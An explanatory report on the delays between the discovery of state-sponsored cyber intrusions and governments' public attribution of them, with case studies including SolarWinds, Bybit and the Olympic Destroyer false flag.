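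Disclosure dates can also mislead in less obvious ways. The UK Electoral Commission discovered its intruders in October 2022 but didn't tell the public until August 2023. Counting from the public announcement gives a lag of 230 days before attribution, while counting from discovery gives about 525.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Intruders entered the company's network in 2019 and later hid a backdoor in Orion. SolarWinds began sending customers updates containing the backdoor in March 2020, according to Tenable's *Solorigate* (2020). About 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then chose a much smaller number to spy on, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies by the White House's count.

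The US Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from its Orion server in late May 2020 but did not understand what it meant, *Wired* reported in 2023. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, exposed the campaign after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account, which would let an intruder pass the login check. On 8 December 2020 FireEye announced that hackers from a nation with "top-tier offensive capabilities" had stolen its tools for testing clients' defences. It didn't name the nation, but the *Washington Post* reported the same day that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was the suspect.

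Five days later, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) traced the intrusion to Orion and described a worldwide campaign. The company called the intruder UNC2452, a label for a group it had not yet identified. American officials became more specific over the following months, though not steadily.

| Date | Who spoke | What they said | Days since 8 December |
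|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye | An unidentified group, UNC2452 | 5 |
| 18 December | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, on the radio | "Pretty clearly" the Russians | 10 |
| 19 December | President Trump, on Twitter | "It may be China (it may!)" | 11 |
| 21 December | Attorney General Barr, at a press conference | "Certainly appears to be the Russians" | 13 |
| 5 January 2021 | FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA | "Likely Russian in origin" | 28 |
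| 15 April 2021 | White House | The SVR, with "high confidence" | 128 |

The government can therefore be said to have taken 10, 28 or 128 days. After 10 days, Pompeo gave a personal conclusion in an interview, and the president contradicted him the next day. After 28 days, the four agencies made the first formal statement, which is why the first table uses 5 January. The Congressional Research Service cites that statement too. But "Russian in origin" describes where the hackers came from, not strictly whom they worked for. The agencies came close to saying that the hackers worked for the state when they added that they believed the purpose was to gather intelligence. The government did not name an organisation until April, after 128 days, when it announced sanctions against Russia.

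The word "likely" also left room for doubt, since on ODNI's scale it can mean a probability as low as 55%. On 15 April, the White House expressed high confidence, and Britain said that the SVR was "highly likely" to be responsible, which means 80 to 90% on the British scale. The two governments used different measures, so their statements do not show which was surer.

Outside experts were still cautious while the rumours about Russia were spreading. In *SolarWinds Attribution*, published by the security company Recorded Future on 30 December, Wetzel (2020) called attribution before evidence "premature and myopic", because an analyst who already has a suspect tends to look only for that suspect's habits. In January Kaspersky found that the backdoor resembled malware used by Turla, another Russian group, which many investigators link to the FSB rather than the SVR. The resemblance could have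 come from shared code or deliberate imitation, so an analyst with only the malware might have correctly identified Russia but named the wrong service.

FireEye, by then called Mandiant, did not publicly merge UNC2452 with APT29, the usual name for the SVR's hackers, until spring 2022. Companies usually tie a campaign to a known group before governments do, but the company that uncovered this one took about a year longer than the White House. FireEye had a great deal of evidence about what the intruders did, but the White House could also draw on intelligence about who they were.

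### Microsoft Exchange

The attack on Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, followed the more common pattern. In January 2021 the security company Volexity noticed intruders taking mail from two customers' servers through flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. On 2 March Microsoft released fixes and blamed Hafnium, a group it judged to be state-sponsored and operating from China.

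The official attribution came on 19 July, 139 days after Microsoft's. The White House said with a "high degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible. That day, the European Union said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. This could also be true of an attack by criminals, so the EU arguably did not name China's government.

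### Bybit: five days

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They had entered through a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software and changed what Bybit's staff saw when approving a transfer. Bybit noticed the theft the same day. Five days later, on 26 February, the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible", without saying "likely" or giving a confidence level.

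The evidence was unusually easy to get because cryptocurrency payments appear in a public ledger, where anyone can follow stolen money without a warrant or secret intelligence. On the day of the theft, an independent investigator known as ZachXBT connected the thieves' accounts to earlier thefts that investigators had already blamed on North Korea. Some of the newly stolen money later went into the same accounts as money from the earlier thefts. Such a link is expensive to fake, because a thief who wanted to frame North Korea would have to send it some of the stolen money.

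The FBI also already had a name for this activity, TraderTraitor, and the Congressional Research Service list cites a warning about it from April 2022. The thieves had already been connected to North Korea, so the FBI only had to show that they had robbed Bybit. In the SolarWinds case, there was no public record of what the intruders copied, and they had used new malware and new servers. FireEye could describe in detail what they did but could not match them to a group it knew.

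The FBI also had a practical reason to make its statement quickly. The thieves were already moving the money, so the bureau published a list of their accounts and asked exchanges to block payments from them. Such a warning is much less useful after a month. An early statement about SolarWinds would not have recovered anything, because exchanges can't block copied files.

The other thefts in the table show that official attribution can be slow even when stolen funds move on a public ledger. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, pointed to North Korean hackers five days after the theft from Harmony, but the FBI took 213 days to do the same. Official attribution has taken even longer without a public ledger. Thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, mostly through ordinary bank transfers, and the United States formally blamed North Korea only in September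 2018.

### What the larger datasets measure

Twenty hand-picked cases are a weak basis for a general rule, but the larger collections mostly don't measure the time from detection to a government naming a state. EuRepoC's figure of four months for most attributions looks much faster than the median of about eight months for espionage above, even though it also includes the time before detection. This is partly because it covers criminals and activists who name themselves.

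Bendiek and colleagues, who use the same database, found that 23 of 41 ransomware attacks in the European Union in 2025 were publicly attributed to a named group. They explain that ransomware gangs mostly identify themselves. The tracker also counts each attribution separately, so if three companies and one government attribute the same incident, it appears in the data four times.

Governments would rarely name the state behind an espionage intrusion within EuRepoC's typical four months. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, so a government would have had to name the state on the day of detection to stay within that period.

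EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting faster. That may be partly true, but recent incidents can't yet have long lags. An operation that began in January 2025 can have a lag of at most 23 months by December 2026. If a government doesn't name the culprit until 2029, the case will be missing from the data until then. EuRepoC warns that later attributions of old operations could change its averages.

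A count of only government attributions would be more useful. As of August 2023, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found, EuRepoC's database held 259 incidents that the victim's own government had attributed. It also compared 164 official attributions by four countries, 109 of them by the United States. Any overall median delay would therefore mostly reflect American practice.

The Congressional Research Service's list of May 2026 covers only official American attributions. It has 47 state campaigns against targets in the United States: 16 by China, 14 by Russia, 11 by Iran and six by North Korea. It gives the years of each campaign and a government document that attributes it, but no detection dates. The median gap between the first year of a campaign and the year of the document is three years. In eight cases both fall in the same year. The longest gap is 20 years, for Snake, malware that Russia's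 FSB used to spy on NATO countries from 2003.

The gap depends heavily on the kind of document that names the state. The median is five years for the 26 campaigns where the list cites the Justice Department, which mostly announces criminal charges, and one year for the other 21, whose attributions mostly rest on technical warnings and joint statements. Charges take longer because prosecutors need evidence they can show a grand jury. *Persistent Enforcement* mentions one indictment unsealed in 2018 that concerned hacking from 2011 to 2015.

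The date on an indictment may also be later than the decision to accuse. In The Record's *A Conversation With the DOJ Attorney Who Is Exposing State-Sponsored Hackers*, a Justice Department lawyer said that prosecutors had brought some charges against Iranians months before making them public. Prosecutors may keep charges secret in the hope of an arrest.

These three- and five-year gaps overstate attribution lags because they include the time before detection, and many of the campaigns went on for years. The list also doesn't always cite the first official statement. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony intrusion 25 days after it was detected, but the list cites charges from February 2021, more than six years later. For the Democratic National Committee, it cites the July 2018 indictment instead of the October 2016 statement.

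In another respect, the list makes the government look faster than it is, because it includes only campaigns that Washington has attributed in a public document. It omits the personnel office breach because the government made no formal accusation. It also omits the Bybit theft, despite the FBI's announcement, so it is incomplete even for official attributions.

Two other datasets include cases in which governments stayed silent. The Tallinn Paper by Derian-Toth and colleagues records who made each public attribution up to March 2020, but it doesn't report lags. Governments took part in only 35% of these attributions, 25% alone and 10% with private actors. Private actors alone made the other 65%.

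The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Nobody had publicly attributed 12 of them, and private actors alone had attributed 48. Governments had named someone in the remaining 22, or 27%, sometimes together with companies and sometimes separately. Both studies drew on the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of suspected state operations, so neither independently confirms the other.

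If these shares are roughly right, we can't calculate a median time to official attribution for all suspected state intrusions. That would require governments to have named someone in at least half of the cases, and they had named no one in 60 of the 82 incidents when the researchers checked. Some governments have probably done so since. But the eight-month figure for espionage covers only cases in which a government accused someone, which had not happened in most of the known incidents.

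## Why do governments wait, or say nothing?

A government may know who was behind an intrusion for months before it says so, and the published dates seldom show how much of that time it spent identifying the intruder. A Dutch case is an exception. On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car parked near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network, and the men had diplomatic passports. The Dutch government announced this on 4 October, 174 days later, although it had needed almost none of that time to work out who was responsible.

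In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions*, Florian Egloff, a researcher at ETH Zurich, distinguishes "sense-making", which is finding out what happened, from "meaning-making", which is influencing how others interpret it. Faster investigations shorten only sense-making. A government that sees nothing to gain from meaning-making may never make a statement.

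### Reasons to keep quiet

In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), Jon Bateman, an American cyber policy researcher, lists twelve reasons not to accuse a state. One is too little confidence in the attribution, but the other eleven could apply even if the government were certain.

Several reasons concern intelligence. An accusation may show the accused how investigators identified them, and they can then close off that source. The Dutch could display the four men's passports, and even a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport, because they had seized these items in The Hague. If the Dutch had learned the same facts by hacking the GRU's computers, they would have risked much more by revealing them.

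A government that is secretly watching an intruder has another reason to wait. It can see what he is looking for or feed him false information, and he will probably change his methods once he knows he has been seen. An accusation by one agency may also spoil the work of an ally that is watching the same group. However, the intruder may keep stealing while they watch him.

Accusations also often have to wait for legal paperwork, because American law requires the government to name the people it charges or sanctions. In October 2020, shortly before a presidential election, US prosecutors charged GRU officers over the attack on the Winter Olympics and other operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* quotes a Justice Department official denying any connection with the election: "We charge the cases when they're ready to be charged." In the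 article's view, the election may still have played a part.

Victims may be better off financially if their government says nothing. Levite and colleagues point out that if a government blames a state for an intrusion, insurers may call it an act of war and refuse to pay for the damage.

### "Because we do it too"

Governments are especially reluctant to condemn espionage that their own services practise. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022) examined five espionage campaigns against the US government between the late 1990s and 2015. In at least four, Washington did not officially name a culprit at the time. Former officials told the researchers that they had not wanted to set a precedent that other states could use against American spying. One compared public attribution to "throwing stones when you're living in a glass house". Michael Hayden, a former head of the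 NSA and the CIA, said of the theft from the government's personnel office that he would have done the same "in a heartbeat".

Governments have sometimes stayed silent despite having information about the intruders. In October 2014 the White House noticed intruders in its unclassified email system. The same intruders had entered the State Department's network, and according to de Volkskrant, the Dutch services had kept the Americans informed about that intrusion. But the following spring a White House spokesman said that naming those responsible was "not in our best interests". One former official said that naming a state would have put the government under pressure to act, and that officials could not agree on a proportionate response.

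These explanations come from a small number of interviews, and former officials may prefer to remember their indecision as a principled choice. Governments' own security failures also explain some of the silence. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz reached classified American military networks, where staff had been using removable drives to move files from unclassified machines. Officials seem to have concluded that the intrusion was as much their own fault as Russia's, so a strong response looked inappropriate.

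### Egloff and Smeets's framework

Egloff and his colleague Max Smeets have organised these considerations into a framework. A government begins with a goal, which might be to enforce a rule, deter the accused, disrupt his work, warn potential victims, bring allies together or win credit for its own intelligence services. Four sets of circumstances then make a public accusation more or less attractive:

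- **Intelligence:** how sure the government is, what it would lose by speaking, whether it would expose tools that are expensive to replace, and whether the story will leak anyway.
- **Severity:** what the intruder wanted, what damage he did, and whether other states regard such behaviour as legitimate.
- **Geopolitical context:** relations with the accused state, and whatever else the two governments are negotiating.
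- **Follow-up:** what the government can do after the accusation, and who will support it.

After weighing these factors, the government can accuse the state publicly, complain to it in private, or share its conclusion only with partners. The framework explains fairly well why the United States complained privately about the theft from its personnel office. The Dutch case shows how the same factors could favour a press conference.

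| Factor | US personnel office, 2015 | The Hague, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Naming China would probably have exposed American capabilities | The Dutch had seized the evidence and had little to lose |
| Severity | Records of 21.5 million people, but officials saw it as ordinary espionage | The attempt failed |
| Geopolitical context | Presidents Obama and Xi were about to meet | Britain had blamed the GRU for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury |
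| Follow-up | The threat of sanctions was useful in private | Seventeen other states gave support within about a day |
| Outcome | Private accusation | Joint press conference with Britain |

Hodgson and colleagues report that American officials quickly recognised methods from earlier Chinese operations in the theft of the personnel records, so identifying the intruders was not the obstacle. The officials raised the theft privately with their Chinese counterparts, who denied it. When the Americans said they were considering sanctions over Chinese espionage more widely, China sent a senior delegation to negotiate. The two presidents then agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property to help its companies. The agreement did not cover spying on governments, such as the theft of the personnel records.

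Damage alone does not determine whether a government speaks, since the enormous theft led to official silence while the failed attempt led to a press conference. But an outsider could not have used the framework to predict either choice. Egloff and Smeets do not weight its factors or offer it as a predictive model. With so many factors, it is easy to find some that fit whatever a government did.

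### What the accusation is for

How long a government can wait depends partly on what it wants to achieve. Bateman sorts the American government's purposes in making accusations into three groups. The first, which officials mention most, is to change behaviour, either by deterring states and individual hackers or by helping potential victims defend themselves. The second is to show other governments what Washington considers unacceptable and to rally allies. The third is to satisfy demands at home for action, or to persuade the public that the threat is real.

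Governments can wait for allies to sign a statement about acceptable behaviour, but a warning to potential victims loses value every day. In July 2021 the White House said its accusation against China over the Microsoft Exchange intrusions would "inform and empower" the people who run computer systems, but Microsoft had released the fixes and named a Chinese group four and a half months earlier. The delay makes more sense if the main purpose was diplomatic. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others made statements at the same time, and NATO condemned Chinese cyber activity for the first time.

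Governments can also warn people early and name the state later or not at all. After an intrusion at the defence company RUAG, the Swiss government described the intruders as the Turla group and published technical details. It concentrated on this technical attribution, which SWP calls the "fast track" because it can go ahead before anyone decides whether to accuse a state. Levite and June Lee find that when senior Western officials acknowledge an intrusion, they more often than not call it the work of a state without saying which one, even when they are confident they know. This gives them time to try quiet diplomacy.

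### Four channels

In the United States, there may be no single decision about when to speak. Lee found that public attributions from 2010 to 2020 came through four distinct channels: technical alerts, criminal charges, official policy statements and unofficial ones. She found that companies' attributions, relations with the accused state and domestic politics had no systematic effect on timing. In her two case studies, timing seemed to depend instead on the circumstances of the agencies involved. The cases were Dragonfly 2.0, a Russian campaign, and Operation Ababil, in which Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic.

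Operation Ababil also shows that attribution through one channel may have little to do with attribution through another. According to Bateman, a US senator openly blamed Iran before anyone in the executive branch did. The Justice Department announced charges only in March 2016, and researchers Bateman cites think it did so largely because big banks wanted some public action. This is a kind of political influence, but it would not show up as a general effect of elections or party politics.

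Lee's result seems to contradict other accounts. Eichensehr thinks politics may largely determine whether an attribution becomes public. *Time*, a book chapter on attribution, argues that political circumstances matter more than how many days have passed, so trying to speed up the technical work can be misguided.

Both views could be right, because Eichensehr is discussing whether governments speak and Lee is discussing when. If politics keeps every official silent about an intrusion, there is no public attribution whose timing Lee could measure. Political pressures may also cancel out on average. In 2015 an approaching summit with China was one reason not to accuse Beijing over the theft of the personnel records. Yet Egloff and Smeets say that in 2014 Washington used its charges against five Chinese army officers as leverage while preparing for a summit. A study that averaged these two cases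 would find that summits had no effect, even though a summit had influenced both decisions.

### German air traffic control

In August 2024 hackers broke into the systems of Germany's air traffic control company. Press reports soon suggested that Russia was responsible. *Cyberattack on German air traffic control*, a note from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described APT28 as a unit of the GRU. The German government did not officially blame anyone until 12 December 2025, about 15 months after the intrusion became public.

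A foreign ministry spokesman then said that Germany could "now clearly attribute" the attack to APT28, according to The Moscow Times. He cited an analysis by the intelligence services, and DW quotes him as saying that the GRU "bears responsibility". Russia called the accusations "absurd". The word "now" suggests that the evidence had only recently become good enough, though the government might also have used it if it had known for a year and had just decided to speak.

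The delay probably had a cause specific to the air traffic control case, rather than a general reluctance to accuse the GRU. In May 2025, German agencies had already joined foreign partners in blaming the same GRU unit for a campaign of more than two years against Western logistics and technology companies, according to BfV (2025), Germany's domestic intelligence service.

The government may have wanted to present several grievances together. On the same day, it accused Russia of spreading disinformation before Germany's February 2025 election and summoned the Russian ambassador. Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the spokesman describing a "massive increase" in hostile Russian activity, from espionage to attempted sabotage. Berlin may also have been preparing its response, since TechCentral.ie's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks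 and election interference* (2025) reports that the government promised countermeasures with its European partners. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to investigation and how much to politics without knowing when the intelligence services reached their conclusion.

### Attributing together

A government that wants allies to join its accusation has to show them evidence and agree on the wording. The Dutch and British used much of the six months before their press conference to persuade other states to make statements. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, have sped up this process. The European Union leaves attribution to each member state. When it imposed its first cyber sanctions in 2020, long after the events concerned, it relied heavily on public reports, so members had to share little intelligence with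 one another. It also said the sanctions did not attribute responsibility to any state.

Bendiek and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 of a specific incident against an EU member. They count an attribution as joint only if several countries make the assessment together, so they exclude solidarity statements like those that followed the Czech accusation against China. They found five joint attributions of incidents against other states, and EU members took part in two.

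Bendiek and colleagues call the absence of joint attributions for operations against EU targets in 2025 concerning, but it is weak evidence that Europeans cooperate less than others. Their database has 179 operations against EU targets that year and 480 outside the EU. If joint attributions were equally common in both groups, one would expect about two for the EU, with roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing none.

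European governments do cooperate on broader accusations. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that the four countries it studied, including Germany, increasingly coordinated their attributions, mostly through joint statements and warnings. On 9 December 2025, at least nine EU members joined the United States and others in a warning that linked two supposedly independent groups of Russian activists to the Russian state. Denmark did not take part, but nine days later it publicly blamed the same two groups for attacks on Danish organisations.

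## How did Olympic Destroyer mislead investigators, and how was it solved?

Of the twenty intrusions compared above, the sabotage of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, took the longest to be officially attributed, at 983 days. It was also a false flag operation, in which the attackers planted evidence in their malware to incriminate North Korea. A security company proved within a month that the evidence was forged, but this did not reveal who had forged it.

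### The attack and the first suspects

On the evening of 9 February 2018, around the time of the opening ceremony, screens went dark and the Wi-Fi failed. The Olympic website also went down, so some spectators could not print their tickets. The organisers restored their systems within about 12 hours and confirmed on 11 February that a cyberattack was the cause.

The next day Mercer and Rascagneres, of Cisco Talos, described the malware, which they named Olympic Destroyer. It stole passwords from each computer it infected and used them to spread to others. It also deleted backups, wiped files on shared drives and left computers unable to restart. They found no sign that it sent any data out, so they concluded that the attackers only wanted to disrupt the Games.

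Within days, researchers had linked the malware to three countries. A later Cisco Talos post and Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* examined the clues and found most of them weak.

| Suspect | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | A file name like those used in the Bangladesh bank theft, a similar way of wiping files, and components that run only when given a password | The file names and wiping method were already public. The password was "123", while North Korea's Lazarus group used 30 or more characters |
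| China | Code shared with a tool of the group APT3, and a function for making encryption keys known only from another group, APT10 | APT3's tool was based on the freely available Mimikatz. Talos left the APT10 match unexplained |
| Russia | Ways of spreading and deleting logs that resembled NotPetya and BadRabbit, two earlier destructive programs | Security blogs had already published the commands for deleting logs |

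Microsoft briefly overstated the resemblance to NotPetya. It reported that Olympic Destroyer used EternalRomance, a leaked method of breaking into Windows computers that NotPetya had also used, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Talos did find that the malware loaded, but never used, fragments of code from a related method. The attackers may have planted the fragments to mislead investigators, or they may have started to write a feature and abandoned it.

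Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) did not name a culprit. Its analysts had found small similarities to Lazarus malware, but thought that so many unrelated resemblances in one program might indicate a false flag. They also warned that software can measure exactly how much code is shared but not what the overlap means. Analysts who count a few shared functions as a link can build a coherent case against North Korea, China or Russia from the same file.

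### What American officials told the press

On 24 February the *Washington Post* reported that Russia's GRU had hacked Olympic computers, as many as 300 of them by early February according to an intelligence report from that month. The story, which the Press Herald (2018) also carried, relied on two anonymous American officials and on intelligence that the US government had not publicly confirmed. The officials said the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses to make North Korea look responsible. Intelligence agencies thought the hackers belonged to the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, or GTsST, which they also blamed for NotPetya.

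The story said it was unclear whether this access had caused the disruption. Several states might have broken into the same network, even if only one released the malware. Kaspersky objected, fairly, that nobody could check the claims of anonymous officials, but the US government formally made much the same accusation in 2020.

### A record of the programmer's tools

On 13 February, Kaspersky found what looked like much better evidence against North Korea. Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that destroys files, had the same "Rich header" as an older piece of Lazarus malware.

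A Rich header is a record of build tools that Microsoft's programming software leaves near the start of most programs it produces. A compiler translates source files into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. The linker also writes the header, which lists each tool that made the pieces, its version and the number of pieces it made. If a program is made from three C++ files, the header has an entry for the C++ compiler with the number three. Microsoft has never documented the header, and the linker lightly scrambles it, so a programmer can easily overlook it.

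The combination of tools and numbers can serve as a fingerprint for a programming project. The wiper's header was identical to the one in a program from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus that robs banks. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), no other file known to the company, harmless or malicious, had a matching header. If the header was genuine, the same people had probably built both programs.

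Other evidence made this hard to believe. The short password was unlike Lazarus, and North Korea had no obvious reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers therefore compared the header with the program it was attached to. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes what they found:

1. The header lists three C++ files built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools, along with some newer libraries. This accurately describes the Bluenoroff program.
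2. The wiper refers to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. The wiper's startup code, which Microsoft's tools add automatically, is a version that comes only from Visual Studio 2010.
4. A program built with Visual Studio 2010 should list the 2010 tools in its header. The wiper's header omits them and instead lists Visual Studio 6 pieces that the wiper does not contain.
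5. When the same code, reconstructed from the wiper, is built with Visual Studio 2010, the resulting program is almost identical but has a completely different header.

Building the wiper could not have produced this header, so somebody must have copied it from the Bluenoroff program. The copying is very unlikely to have been an accident, because ordinary programming does not move a header from one finished program to another.

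A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its header appeared genuine. It shut computers down immediately, whereas the first version waited 60 minutes. According to the second copy's timestamp, the attackers built it at 10:42 GMT, more than an hour and a half after the attack on ski hotels in Pyeongchang began. Kaspersky inferred that they had hurriedly made a faster version and forgotten to add the false header.

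Timestamps are easy to fake, but the upload shows that this file existed about three hours after its timestamp. US prosecutors later said that the attackers launched the wiper at one of the Games' IT suppliers at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time (10:42 GMT), which matches the timestamp. The prosecutors could have taken the time from the same file, so this may not be independent confirmation.

### What the forgery proved

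Kaspersky published its analysis on 8 March. Although the company is Russian, the result is hard to see as a favour to Moscow, because it removed the best evidence against another suspect. Other researchers could also check it. In October, Rascagnères and Mercer (2018) agreed in *Who wasn't responsible for Olympic Destroyer* that someone had copied the header. They thought it described Visual Studio 2003 rather than Visual Studio 6, but found that the attackers had used Visual Studio 2010. They noted that code-comparison tools generally ignore Rich headers, so the forgers had gone to considerable trouble over a clue that many analysts would have missed.

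Kaspersky's accounts differ on whether the forgery ever fooled it. In its technical post, the company says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. In a press release published a day later, it says the match and other similarities had led researchers to a "preliminary conclusion" that Lazarus was responsible. They changed their minds after examining an infected site in South Korea.

Proof that the header was forged did not strictly clear North Korea. Its Lazarus group could have planted a faulty copy of its own header so that investigators would discover the forgery and rule Lazarus out. Kaspersky considered this but thought it unlikely, because the trick would have worked only if investigators were skilled enough to find both the header and the mistake. The theory also did not explain the motive.

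### Following the servers

Kaspersky learned more about the attackers from records outside the malware. A ski hotel in Pyeongchang gave the company access to an infected server and the logs of its internet connections. The attackers had released the malware there from the server that controlled the hotel's ski lifts and gates, which stopped working.

The logs led to a command server in Argentina. A reseller in Bulgaria said someone had bought it on 10 October 2017 and connected from an internet address in Norway. But that address belonged to NordVPN, a commercial service that hides its customers' addresses. Kaspersky also connected the buyer to a domain with Swedish contact details. The email address behind the domain led to a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended before the investigators had located the attackers.

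The hotel's network also contained a script that closely resembled one in a malicious Word document. Researchers had been finding such documents since December in emails aimed at organisations involved in the Games. The document also contained a stray reference to NordVPN. Neither clue was conclusive, but together they suggested that the saboteurs had also sent the emails. Check Point Research's *New Strain of Olympic Destroyer Droppers* explains that researchers could then track the group by looking for similar documents, without knowing who was in it.

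The group's new targets included laboratories in Europe and Ukraine that work on chemical and biological threats, and financial organisations in Russia. IT-Online's *Malware strikes geopolitical targets Asian APTs* (2018) reports that by July Kaspersky saw a "low to medium confidence" link to Sofacy, another name for the Russian group APT28. In a separate post, Kaspersky argued that the attackers' habits were better evidence than technical traces, because imitating a group's habits requires knowing how it works. Some of the habits it had cited were weak evidence, though. Sofacy had also used NordVPN and the same hosting service, but anyone with bitcoin could rent them.

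If the later official account is right, Kaspersky's tentative link pointed to the right country and intelligence service but the wrong unit. Rascagnères and Mercer, who worked mainly from the malware, had still not named a culprit in October 2018.

### Six officers

On 19 October 2020 the United States announced charges against six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, also known as GTsST, which security researchers call Sandworm. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) covers Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and attacks in Ukraine, France and Georgia. Prosecutors allege that two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, wrote parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. The early comparison with NotPetya therefore pointed to the right people, although analysts were right to treat it as weak evidence at the time.

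According to the indictment, the officers were inside the network of one of the Games' IT suppliers by 21 December 2017, 50 days before the attack. In January they took passwords from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers. They had also studied samples of Lazarus malware in the preceding months so they could imitate it. Shortly after releasing Olympic Destroyer, they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.

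Prosecutors describe the campaign as a response to the International Olympic Committee's decision on 5 December 2017 to ban Russia's team over doping. Athletes the committee judged clean could compete, but not under the Russian flag. The ban cannot have prompted the first preparations, which came before it, though the long investigation that led to the ban might have. Prosecutors say the officers began preparing the malicious emails in early November and the malware attack on 4 December. The Argentine server that Kaspersky traced was bought in October.

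The indictment gives one specific technical link between the emails and the sabotage. In the week of the attack, one of the officers used infrastructure also used for Olympic Destroyer to create email accounts in the name of the chief executive of a company that supplied timing devices to the Games. He then used one of the accounts to send a malicious email to a different company, which ran the official timekeeping. The prosecutors do not explain how they know that the officers studied Lazarus malware. They may have had access to the officers' accounts or computers, where they would have found far more information than in the malware.

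In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), the US Department of Justice thanks South Korea, Britain's intelligence services, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Cisco for their help, and notes that the charges are only accusations.

Britain made its own accusation the same day, in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). It had "high confidence" that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible, but it applied that rating to a list of attacks and published little evidence for this one. Britain said the GRU posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, but the American indictment names only Lazarus as a group the attackers imitated. It is therefore unclear whether the attackers deliberately planted the similarities to Chinese malware or whether some came from borrowed tools. Moscow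 has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to the Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

### When each question was answered

| Finding | First public source | Days after the attack | Days to official attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Rich header was forged | Kaspersky, 8 March 2018 | 27 | 983, for the imitation of Lazarus generally |
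| Russia was responsible | Anonymous US officials, 24 February 2018 | 15 | 983 |
| The unit was GTsST | Intelligence agencies, cited in the press on 24 February 2018 | 15 | 983 |
| Six named officers took part | US Department of Justice, 19 October 2020 | 983 | 983 |

The accusation against Russia became public 12 days before Kaspersky's proof of the forgery, so it did not depend on that work. The forgery confused public analysis for weeks, and the lack of an official statement left companies without confirmation for about 32 months. Governments may not have been misled for that long, because some American officials already believed on 24 February that the GRU was posing as North Korea. If their agencies were sure by then, they spent the remaining 968 days on something else, such as gathering evidence for a court or deciding when to speak.

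The published record does not show how sure the agencies were. The officials gave no confidence level, and it was unclear from the press report whether the GRU's access had caused the disruption. In October 2020 the US attorney in Pittsburgh said his office had worked for "more than two years" to expose the officers, but he did not say when it had identified them. In July 2018, five months after the Olympics, prosecutors charged one of the six, Anatoliy Kovalev, over interference in the 2016 US election. They could therefore name at least one member of the unit by then, though they may not yet have connected him to the attack on the Games.

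## What other deceptions have states used, and how long did they last?

Few recorded false flags are as technically careful as Olympic Destroyer's forged header. More often, states have invented a group to claim an attack, worked through servers run by another state's spies, planted foreign words and tools, or disguised sabotage as extortion. Investigators recognized the crudest of these deceptions within days. Espionage run through other spies' servers stayed hidden from the public for a year and a half or more.

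### Invented groups

At 20:40 on 8 April 2015, all 12 channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde went off the air. The hackers posted threats against France on its Facebook and Twitter pages in the name of a "Cyber Caliphate" linked to Islamic State. Jihadists had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier, so the claim was believable, and Davis and colleagues write that people immediately and widely accepted it.

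French investigators were more careful. The BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* reports that France's cyber agency advised the station's director-general, Yves Bigot, to say only that the messages claimed to be from Islamic State. The intruders had first entered the network on 23 January, studied how the station transmitted its programmes, and then written malware to destroy the transmission equipment. They used seven points of entry, including a Dutch company that supplied the studios' cameras.

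On 9 June, 62 days after the attack, a French judicial source said the investigation was looking at APT28, according to SecurityWeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for 'Cyber Caliphate' Attack on TV5Monde* reports that somebody had typed the attack code in Cyrillic during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, which an impostor could have arranged. The article also reports stronger evidence from the Cyber Caliphate's own website, which used a server and a domain seller that APT28 had used before and had an internet address in the same block as other APT28 machines.

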